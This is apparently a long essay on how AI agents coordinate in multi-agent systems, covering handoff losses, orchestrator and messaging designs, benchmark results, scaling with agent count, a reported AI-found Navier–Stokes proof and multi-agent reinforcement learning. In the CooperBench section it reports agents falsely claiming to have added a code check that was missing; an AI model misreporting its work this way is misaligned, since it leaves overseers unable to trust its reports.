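*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) summarises a classification that includes four such faults. The cancelled invoices are a data gap, the two meanings of "total" are referential drift, and the unreadable attachment is a capability gap. The fourth, signal corruption, would have occurred if the summary had said that the client wanted a point instead of a comma.

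Forwarding all five emails would have prevented some of these mistakes, but not the disagreement about tax, because nobody had settled the tax question when the orchestrator handed out the tasks.

### Orchestrators and free messaging

In most multi-agent systems, sub-agents report only to the orchestrator. They usually can't contact each other, even when one has information that another needs. If a sub-agent finds its instructions unclear, it can either interrupt the work to ask the orchestrator or make an assumption that may be wrong. Noam Brown described these drawbacks in a September 2026 interview with Patel, according to a Chinese account, InfoQ's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (2026).

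OpenAI's own system has much less structure. Any agent can message any other at any time, and the message goes directly into the recipient's context. The agents work out for themselves how to organise, and Brown likens the result to people collaborating over Slack, a workplace chat program. With this design, the agent building the invoice file could tell the help writer that the file's totals include tax. OpenAI also trains its agents to cooperate, so the design may not be the only reason they work well together.

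Agents working in parallel are less efficient than one agent because none of them has all the context, as Brown told Patel (2026) in *Noam Brown*. Letting agents message each other freely doesn't give each one the full picture, and the messages themselves take up context. If each of 100 agents sent every other agent a 200-word update, each would have to read almost 20,000 words.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao and Mirhoseini, 2026) proposes a third design, in which a shared record and a queue of tasks replace the orchestrator. Agents claim tasks from the queue, publish their findings immediately, and correct each other's findings. This reduces the time an orchestrator would spend waiting for its sub-agents and makes agents less likely to rediscover what another agent has already found. On several sets of long coding tasks, the design was more accurate than Codex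 and Anthropic's Claude Code, including when those systems used their own sub-agents.

Sharing works especially well when agents can easily test what they tell one another. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents compress a program that recognises handwritten digits in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Four agents with a shared directory and no set roles reduced it to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. Any agent could confirm another's discovery by running it, which probably made the handoffs easy. Park and colleagues caution that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress.

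Some developers combine an orchestrator with messaging. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) writes that he used to be the only connection between his agents, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. In summer 2026, Codex became able to start new threads and send messages between them. Groth now has an orchestrator for each project that creates and coordinates the other agents but doesn't build anything itself.

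*OpenCollab* (2026) found in experiments that agents given a plan for who hands work to whom may never make the planned handoffs. A poor result might therefore come from agents ignoring the plan rather than from the plan itself. Handoffs are more reliable when ordinary computer code starts each one.

### Failures in the systems of 2025

In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems. It concluded that "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems" (quoted in harryfloyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). Cognition's example was a request to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the argument, describes how one sub-agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game, and the orchestrator then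 has to combine the two.

Sub-agents need more than the original request, because by the time an agent delegates work it has usually looked things up and made decisions that affect what the request means. Cognition's Walden Yan therefore recommended giving sub-agents the full history of what the main agent saw and did, according to jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025). But sub-agents that work at the same time still can't see one another's decisions, so they may choose different styles or write the same code twice.

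Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined failures more systematically. They ran seven popular multi-agent frameworks on over 200 tasks, and six experts helped to sort what went wrong into 14 types. Depending on the framework and the test, between 41% and 87% of tasks failed. The types fall into three groups, with these shares of all the faults:

- system design, 44%, which includes agents that disobey the task's requirements, repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop;
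- misalignment between agents, 32%, which includes agents that guess instead of asking, or ignore what a colleague tells them;
- checking, 24%, which includes agents that stop too early or approve a wrong result.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats another widely quoted set of shares (42%, 37% and 21%). The order of the three groups is the same in both sets. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a place where a firm could add a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

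Imas and colleagues cite the failure rates as evidence that AI coordinates poorly, but the detailed results only partly support this. The most common fault was repeating a step, at about 16%. In the misalignment group, the most common was an agent acting against its own reasoning, at 13%, while withholding information from another agent accounted for less than 1%. An agent working alone can also repeat steps or contradict itself. Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks, but their study doesn't show that a single agent would have completed the failed tasks. Clearer roles and extra checks improved the results, which suggests that some of the failures were due to how people had set up the systems.

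A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It can help a developer diagnose a failure, but it doesn't show how often agents communicate just as badly and still succeed.

### Two agents in one codebase

Researchers can separate coordination from competence by giving the same work to one agent and to two. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CooperBench* with 652 pairs of software features. When two agents worked together, each had to build one feature in its own copy of the codebase, and the researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's next prompt, much as in the system Brown describes. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time,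 about half as often as one agent that built both features.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly increase their success. Merge conflicts occur when two agents change the same lines of code. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for those that didn't. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so their work failed even though it merged without conflicts.

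Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the final code. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, so better messages alone would fix only a minority of the problems.

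*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with newer models. Two developers who may not know about each other each give an agent a request. Some pairs of requests lead to conflicting edits. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants it in descending order. One line of code can do both, but if each agent rewrites the line for only its own request, the two versions can't simply be combined. In other pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, which they don't if one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a different format.

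The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 pairs of conflicting requests and 35 pairs that had to fit together.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Orchestrator with a sub-agent for each request | 58% | 77% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
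| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

When requests conflicted, letting agents message each other helped with only two more pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Showing each agent the other's request and telling them to solve both together helped far more, bringing them close to the orchestrator, which also starts with both requests. In this test, the information agents started with mattered more than whether they used an orchestrator or free messaging. However, messaging between agents that had both requests used more computing. On conflicting requests, it used 2.7 times as much as a single agent, measured in weighted tokens, compared with 1.6 times for the orchestrator.

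The agents with a message channel mostly tried to tell each other about their requests. In 88% of conversations about conflicting requests they discussed the right piece of code, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But messages waited in a file or an inbox until the recipient checked, which the agents rarely did. They left about a third of the messages unread and read little more than a fifth before starting to edit. Automatic delivery would fix this, although it didn't help the older models that Khatua and colleagues tested. Even pairs that agreed on a correct design sometimes failed, because they used different names or quotation marks, or because each left the merging to the other.

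Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern in three open-weight models, each tested in two coding systems. On the pairs of conflicting requests that Opus was also tested on, these models averaged 72% when one agent had both requests, better than Opus's 62%. But no model scored above 28% with two agents that were unaware of each other. In 92% of single-agent failures, the code didn't meet the requirements. In 58% of failures by parallel agents on conflicting requests, each agent's code worked by itself.

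Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that clash or depend on each other, so the results don't show how often agents would interfere with each other in ordinary work. They also tested only pairs of agents. Having the two agents take turns worked fairly well and cost about the same as having them work in parallel, but in a company with thousands of agents, most would spend their time waiting for a turn.

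### One writer with several advisers

Cognition (2026) revised its advice in April and announced that it had built multi-agent features into Devin. It now believes that a narrower kind of system works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. This fits the later results of Mediratta and colleagues, where agents taking turns did much better than agents editing at once. However, Cognition sells Devin and has an interest in showing that it works.

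ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three arrangements that Cognition uses. A coding agent can pass its work to a separate reviewer, a small model can consult a larger one on hard questions, and a manager agent can delegate to others. According to the blog gu-log, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and about 58% of the bugs are severe.

Cognition's reviewer starts without the coding agent's context, although Yan had recommended sharing context with sub-agents. An agent that has followed the whole discussion tends to accept its assumptions. The software developer Clement Pang said at a November 2026 event that reviewers who hadn't seen the discussion regularly noticed an option the original agent had never considered (Wroblewski, 2026, *Crazy Agent Scale*). A firm may therefore want to give full context to the agents that do the work and less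 to those that check it.

The number of handoffs matters too. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that used separate agents to plan, do, review and revise work, then found that the agents lost context at each handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. This supports giving one agent as many consecutive, connected tasks as it can handle.

### Who may decide and who has to fix it

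An instruction to a sub-agent usually describes the work but not what the sub-agent may decide. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that whoever delegates a task must also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set clear roles and limits, explain the purpose of the work, and have a way to establish trust. In the invoice example, the sub-agent building the file might have the authority to choose its layout but not to change any invoices. It would be responsible for making the file work with the download page, and the orchestrator would be accountable to the client.

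*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, covers verification in more detail. A team keeps a register of what it has delegated, how much freedom the AI has and why. It sets aside time for checking, records how often reviewers accept faulty work, and can take a task back from the AI at any point. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) tries to calculate, while the work is under way, how much authority to hand over, and to trace accountability through a chain of delegating agents.

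There is little direct evidence of how much these proposals would help. The closest comes from experiments by Mediratta and colleagues in which some agents knew each other's requests. In 85% of their conversations about conflicting requests, these agents assigned one of themselves to the disputed code. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Assigning an owner may not explain the entire difference, because agents may also have found it easier to divide the work on easier pairs of requests. In 15% of conversations, one agent did everything while the other withdrew.

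### What longer context and better models would fix

Missing context was the largest cause of failure in the tests by Mediratta and colleagues. When requests conflicted, two agents unaware of each other did 46 percentage points worse than one agent with both requests. They recovered 40 of those points when they could exchange messages and knew about the other request. Much of this loss is avoidable when somebody already has the information. An orchestrator with the client's emails can forward all of them with almost no effort, and a longer context lets a sub-agent read more of the project's history. In this respect, AI handoffs should become much better than human ones.

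A longer context helps less with decisions that agents make after they split up. Opus 4.8's context of a million tokens had ample room for a single agent to handle both requests, but the separate agents needed to learn of each other's choices before building on their own choices. A firm can arrange this by making one agent wait, putting one agent in charge of the shared part, or delivering messages automatically and training agents to act on them.

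More information can even do harm. When agents took turns editing code, Mediratta and colleagues sometimes showed them the history of earlier edits as well as the current code. With the history, the share of handoffs in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work doubled from 15% to 30%. Agents often judged the earlier edits against their own request and replaced those edits as failed attempts to meet it. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as part of the product and extended it. A longer context wouldn't prevent this mistake, though a model with better judgment might avoid it.

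Better models seem more likely to reduce the loss from poor instructions than any other loss. Khatua and colleagues found many vague, late or inaccurate messages among agents based on 2025 models, while the newer agents in the later study mostly discussed the right things. The two studies used different tasks and judged messages differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. A better orchestrator would also notice more often that it had left out the comma. But if the client never mentioned the comma, no orchestrator could pass it on, although a good one might ask about it.

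Better models should also catch more errors in each piece of work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an error that more careful agents would have avoided, in which the later agents in a forecasting chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. But it also describes a group in which peer criticism led agents to drop a correct minority view, so adding reviewers does not always help.

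Checking each piece separately doesn't show whether the pieces work together, however good the checker is. Mediratta and colleagues let some agents run the tests that would later be used to judge their work. On conflicting requests, a single agent with the tests for both succeeded 98% of the time. Two agents that could each run only the tests for their own request succeeded 38% of the time, because they couldn't check whether their work fitted together. Better models won't close that gap unless someone also tests the combined result. This is fairly easy for software, since a computer can run the finished program. A firm that divides a marketing plan or a negotiation among several agents often has no such test and may not discover a mismatch until a customer does.

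## What is gained by adding more agents

Developers keep adding agents despite the losses at handoffs, mainly to save time. AI models usually do better the longer they think about a problem. Brown, speaking to Patel, compared this to a student doing better on an exam with five hours than with five minutes. But few people would wait three years for an answer. Several agents working at once can fit more thinking into the same time, though less efficiently.

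### Four agents in half the time

In July 2026 OpenAI began to sell this trade-off as Ultra, a setting of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that runs four agents by default. One of the four acts as the orchestrator, as OpenAI explains in a guide for developers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | One agent | Four agents | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
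| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

Each of the three extra agents therefore adds a percentage point or less. The gain in speed is larger. In the interview that InfoQ translated, Brown said that four agents finish some tests in half the time at twice the cost, and that sixteen agents follow a similar pattern but are slightly less efficient. OpenAI estimates these times and costs by simulation and warns that real ones may vary substantially.

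Four agents work twice as fast as one, so the three extra agents add an average of a third of one agent's speed each. If sixteen agents were twice as fast as four, the next twelve would add an average of a sixth each. Speed would then grow with the square root of the number of agents, and so would the cost of finishing the task. Sixteen agents are slightly less efficient than that, so the last twelve add a little less than a sixth each.

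An agent costs almost nothing while it waits for another, so waiting can't explain the doubled cost. About half of what the four agents do must be work a single agent could skip, such as reading material another agent has already read, repeating its searches or writing messages.

Adding agents can be worthwhile even when it raises the total cost. Suppose one agent would take ten days and $1,000 of computing to build a feature for the software company, while four would take five days and $2,000. The company should use four if having the feature five days earlier is worth more than the extra $1,000.

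How much time extra agents save depends on the task. Brown thinks web research can be divided among agents extremely well and mathematics quite well, but he suspects that 10,000 agents would be little help in writing a novel. Agents can read different websites without consulting each other, and a mathematician can use a colleague's proven result without knowing how she found it. But an agent writing chapter twenty of a novel has to know what happened in the first nineteen chapters and how the characters talk.

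### One budget for the whole team

Ultra's four agents can use more computing than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave single agents and teams the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets.

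| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team that debates | Team that doesn't communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

In the last column, a program joined the agents' answers together without comparing them. In the sixth set, which contained command-line tasks, an orchestrator reduced success from 34% to 28%. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents when averaged over all tasks and team designs.

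Teams did best on financial analysis because it has parts that agents can research separately. One agent read news about regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these parts one after another and lacked the capacity to study them in depth.

Every team did badly at planning. Success fell by 39% in a hybrid design that combined an orchestrator with direct messages, and by 70% among agents that didn't communicate. In the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for an object, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. An orchestrated team split the same job among three agents, but only the third agent's work was necessary. The team had the first agent research the recipe and the second check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

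When the budget is fixed at 4,800 tokens per attempt, each message between agents leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. A single agent took about 7 turns per attempt and an orchestrated team took about 28, so the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team had 170. The planning losses are therefore good evidence that coordination uses many tokens, but they don't show that a team would fail if it had enough tokens to coordinate. The budget is also very small by current standards, about the length of a long magazine article.

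Imas and colleagues also quote the study's finding that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' work. With an orchestrator, it was 4.4. The rate of failed tasks could not have risen 17-fold, since single agents already failed 53% of the time, and it rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the designs.

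Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. But Ultra improved on single agents that scored between 71% and 90%, and in their own study debate helped with office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%. Ultra's larger budget and newer model may explain its gains. The statistical support for the threshold is also weak, because the term that measures whether a better single agent makes extra agents less useful is no longer significant when Kim and colleagues account for correlation between results on the same set of tasks.

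### More agents or longer thinking

Ord estimates in *Swarm scaling* (2026) that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. According to Imas and colleagues, Ord finds that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of extending a single agent's reasoning, so a company with no deadline could let one agent think for longer instead.

A power of one half would produce this result. Four agents would then accomplish as much as one agent thinking for twice as long, so each doubling of the team would be worth half a doubling of thinking time. Brown's figures for four agents fit this rule. Imas and colleagues point out that the estimate omits the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use a team.

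Agents that all discuss the same question gain even less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared AI debates with an old experiment in which people pulled on a rope and each person contributed less as the group grew. They fitted the formula

total output = nᵗ

where n is the size of the group. The power t was 0.55 for the rope-pullers, 0.13 for agents debating mathematics problems, and 0.01 for agents debating hard exam questions. By this formula eight people pull about three times as hard as one, but eight agents are worth only 1.3 agents on the mathematics problems and 1.02 on the exam questions.

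One explanation is that the agents tend to be right or wrong together. If ρ measures how closely their results agree, n agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the exam questions ρ was 0.85, and however large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/0.85, or about 1.2. These agents all worked on one short question and had nothing to divide. The low powers are a reason to doubt that more reviewers of the same kind will catch many more mistakes, but they say little about teams whose members do different work.

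### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used far larger teams of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had been asking since the 1930s whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster without limit while its energy stays finite.

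OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the effort:

- On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents worked in groups. They could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
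- Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- The researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put these into new prompts. They also moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.
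- On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. In the orchestrated teams that Kim and colleagues tested, agents sent about one for every 450 tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents evidently worked mostly on their own and communicated only occasionally.

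OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's staff also steered the agents by choosing the problems, deciding which one deserved more agents and passing ideas between groups. Some of the direction may have come from outside the company. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had just solved another version of the Euler problem, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers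 nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

### How much credit the team deserves

InfoQ reports that Brown gives multiple agents less than 10% of the credit for the proof. He thinks OpenAI succeeded mainly because its general model was very capable and could work on a problem for a long time. He also thinks multi-agent systems get too much attention because they are new and striking. Since he works on such systems himself, he would have more reason to exaggerate their contribution than to play it down.

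It is hard to know what a percentage means here, because the model and the number of agents each make the other more useful. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would have found nothing, and one copy of the strong model might have taken longer than anyone was willing to wait. A clearer question is how long one agent would have needed. OpenAI had not tried this when Brown spoke in September, and the answer depends heavily on how speed grows with the number of agents:

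| If the speed of n agents grows as | 10,000 agents are faster than one by a factor of | One agent would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| n (no losses) | 10,000 | about 100 years |
| n^0.68 (the top of Ord's range) | about 525 | about 5 years |
| n^0.5 (Brown's figures for four agents) | 100 | about 1 year |
| n^0.13 (debate on mathematics problems) | about 3 | about 12 days |

These estimates extrapolate from much smaller teams on much easier problems, and they assume that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, although OpenAI moved agents to the problem during that time. Brown is right that the number of agents mattered little if the true figure is close to twelve days, but if it is close to a hundred years, nobody would have the proof without them.

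A single agent would also have had handoffs of a kind. The 10,000 agents used around 13 million tokens each, so one agent working at that rate for a year would produce about 1.3 billion, more than a thousand times the size of a million-token context. It would have to keep summarising its work and continuing from the summaries, and it could leave out an important detail just as an orchestrator can.

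Brown points out that even a single-agent run on Navier–Stokes would add only one data point. He would rather see how performance changes with 64, 128 and 256 agents, because systematic comparisons at 10,000 agents would cost too much.

### From a proof to a firm

A search for a proof tolerates failure unusually well, because one success is enough and an agent that takes a wrong turn wastes only its own effort. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, and their attempts are independent. At least one of a thousand agents will then succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 will almost always succeed. A firm usually needs all of its parts to work, as in Kremer's model, so ten thousand attempts at a better advertisement won't make up for errors in the software company's accounts.

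A search also needs some way to recognise success. In this example, about ten of the 10,000 agents would find a proof, and someone would have to tell their work from the failures. Lean can check a finished proof. OpenAI describes using it only after the agents had their solution, so the agents probably had to judge many unfinished ideas without it, but mathematicians can often check a step by reading it. Nobody can check a pricing strategy by reading it, so the company's managers would have no reliable way to choose among 10,000 proposals.

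Some business problems have a good test. A company can measure whether a program runs faster, or confirm a security flaw by exploiting it. Large teams of agents should be useful on such problems, and Ultra's gains on SEC-Bench Pro suggest that small teams already are.

The measurements of parallel agents can also understate how productive large firms would be. Brown and Ord consider many agents working on one problem, but a firm with a thousand customers has a thousand mostly separate problems. A thousand copies that each answered a different customer's questions would do almost a thousand times as much as one copy, with hardly any coordination. A single power therefore can't describe a whole firm, which is another reason not to use Ord's estimates as the coordination score in the formula for the best firm size.

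In other parts of a firm, extra agents soon stop saving time because the work has to wait for something they can't speed up. If a product takes 100 days to develop and customers need 40 of those days to try it out, adding agents can't cut the total below 40 days, so development can go at most two and a half times as fast. Brown expects the same problem in AI research, where experiments take time to run and some can't start until others have finished.

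Of the tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, the office tasks are probably the most like everyday work in a firm. On those tasks, the best team improved on a single agent by only 6%. Their statistical model picks the best design in 87% of cases not used to build it, but it predicts success rates much less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. A firm would have to run its own comparisons before deciding how many agents to use for payroll or sales.

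In the same study, orchestrated teams doing web research did better with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator than with weak sub-agents and a strong orchestrator, whichever company's models the researchers used. This suggests putting the best models in the sub-agents, whereas Patel would spend heavily on the AI at the top. But the orchestrator in this test only had to divide a research question among a few agents, which is much easier than deciding what a company should make.

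## Whether training can teach agents to work together

Most of the language models in these teams learned to work alone. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that developers train most models separately and do not specifically optimise them for coordination.

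Practising alone could explain some of the faults that agents show in teams. An agent that fixes a bug by itself can safely assume that the code will stay as it left it. It has no messages to read and nobody to ask about an unclear instruction, so it may as well guess. Two studies found behaviour in teams that would be reasonable for an agent that had only ever worked alone. Khatua and colleagues found agents that received a partner's plan and then worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, agents left about a third of their messages unread.

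This explanation is hard to confirm, because AI companies publish little about how much practice their models get with other agents. The models have also read a great deal of human writing about teamwork, so they probably know about it. But a model may write a good essay on delegation and still not ask a colleague an obvious question. Multi-agent training tries to change this behavior by rewarding agents for work they do together.

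### Three difficulties

In the basic procedure, several agents work on a task, each acting on its own instructions and any messages it has received. A program scores the combined result, and training updates each agent's policy, which is its way of choosing what to do next given what it has seen. The process then repeats. The agents can be different models or copies of one model.

Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) warn in *MARFT* that applying methods that work for one agent to several agents often leads to unstable training, agents that do nothing, and inefficient communication.

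One difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which agent's actions earned the team's reward. Suppose the software company trains two agents to build its invoice export. One writes the code for the file, the other builds the download page, and each gets its part right half the time. The team earns 1 if the export works and 0 if it doesn't. Four typical attempts look like this:

| Attempt | File code | Download page | Team reward | Reward minus average |
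|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |

Training encourages what both agents did when the last column is positive and discourages it when the column is negative. In attempt 2, the second agent's page was broken, so training discourages the first agent from writing good code. This evens out over many attempts, since correct file code earns an average of +0.25 and wrong code earns −0.25. But the problem gets much worse in larger teams. If ten agents each get their part right half the time, the team succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Even when a given agent does its own part well, the team still fails 511 times out of 512.

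The company could instead reward each agent for its own part. Someone would then have to decide what each part was worth, and an agent rewarded only for a correct file would have no incentive to make sure the page could use it. Liu and colleagues warn that separate rewards must be designed carefully for each role and can give agents conflicting incentives.

Partners also change as they learn. Suppose the first agent's code produces one file per year and the second agent's page expects one per month. After a failure, training may push the first agent toward monthly files and the second toward yearly ones, so their work still doesn't match. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, explain that standard single-agent methods assume the environment behaves the same way throughout training. When several agents learn at once, what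 one has learned about its partner may stop being true.

The last difficulty is that agents can settle into working separately even though they would do better together. In this example, two agents share a score that depends on whether each tries to do the whole job or only its half:

| | B does the whole job | B does its half |
|---|---|---|
| A does the whole job | 6 | 3 |
| A does its half | 3 | 10 |

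If two agents each do the whole job, the company keeps one version and throws the other away. If each does half, both can be more thorough. But if only one does half, its work clashes with the other's complete version, and the result is worse than if neither had tried to split the job.

An agent that experiments with doing half while its partner works alone cuts the score from 6 to 3, and training discourages it from trying again. Let p be the probability that its partner does half. The agent's expected score is

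- 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p if it does half;
- 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p if it does the whole job.

Doing half the work earns more than doing all of it only when p is above 0.3. Agents used to working alone might start at 0.1, where doing half earns 3.7 and doing everything earns 5.7. Training then makes them divide the work less and less. If they had started at 0.5, the same training would have taught them to divide it every time. A shared reward therefore isn't enough to teach agents who start low to divide the work. They also need some initial inclination to cooperate or a temporary reason to try it.

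### Rewarding a pair of agents

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of language models with a method that works like the last column of the credit table. The agents attempt the same task several times, and training uses

team reward in this attempt − average team reward over the group of attempts

to update all of them. Older methods for training teams often use another model to estimate how valuable each situation is, but that becomes impractical when every possible reply in English counts as a different action. Comparing attempts with one another avoids the need for such a model. It doesn't separate the agents' contributions, since each still receives the same number.

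In the writing experiments, two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, worked at the same time without seeing each other's text. In the first task, one agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a detailed one. In the second, they wrote the introduction to a scientific paper from its abstract. One agent covered the background, and the other covered the methods and experiments. The reward depended on suitable lengths, similar vocabulary and the use of transition words.

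| Arrangement | Score on summaries | Score on introductions | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 37 | 45 | about 6.5 |
| Two untrained agents, working in parallel | 23 | 60 | 2.1 |
| Two untrained agents, one after the other | 22 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Two untrained agents, after one round of discussion | 22 | 77 | 4.3 |
| Two agents trained together, working in parallel | 95 | 93 | 2.1 |

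Untrained agents did well on the introductions if one could read the other's text first. Trained agents did slightly better without reading each other's text, and took half the time. They had evidently learned what to expect of each other, so they no longer needed to exchange messages about it. People who have worked together for years can do the same. In an automated firm, this would save time and context.

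Going by the reported speeds and times, the single model and the trained pair both produced roughly 420 tokens per answer, so the pair didn't win by writing more. But only the trained agents had practised for this particular reward. Most of the gain on summaries came from getting the lengths right, and a single model could also learn to do that and to use more transition words. A fairer comparison would give a single model the same training. The experiment is good evidence that two small models can learn to fit their work together, but not that training a pair is better than training one model.

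### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained a much larger system, an agent swarm, for its Kimi K2.5 model. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as an orchestrator that creates sub-agents during the work, gives each its own role, tools and context, and runs them in parallel.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes training only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and their weights stay fixed. The orchestrator learns from what they send back, much as it would learn from a web page. Keeping the weights fixed removes the problem of partners that change as they learn. It also makes credit assignment easier, because training never has to decide which sub-agent to change. To save compute, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones.

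Freezing the sub-agents doesn't stop the orchestrator from doing everything itself. Moonshot calls this serial collapse, and the reward works against it:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

- r_parallel is a bonus for creating sub-agents, so that the orchestrator tries delegating.
- r_finish rewards sub-agents for completing their tasks. Without it, the orchestrator could collect the first bonus by launching dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do.
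- r_perf is the quality of the final result.

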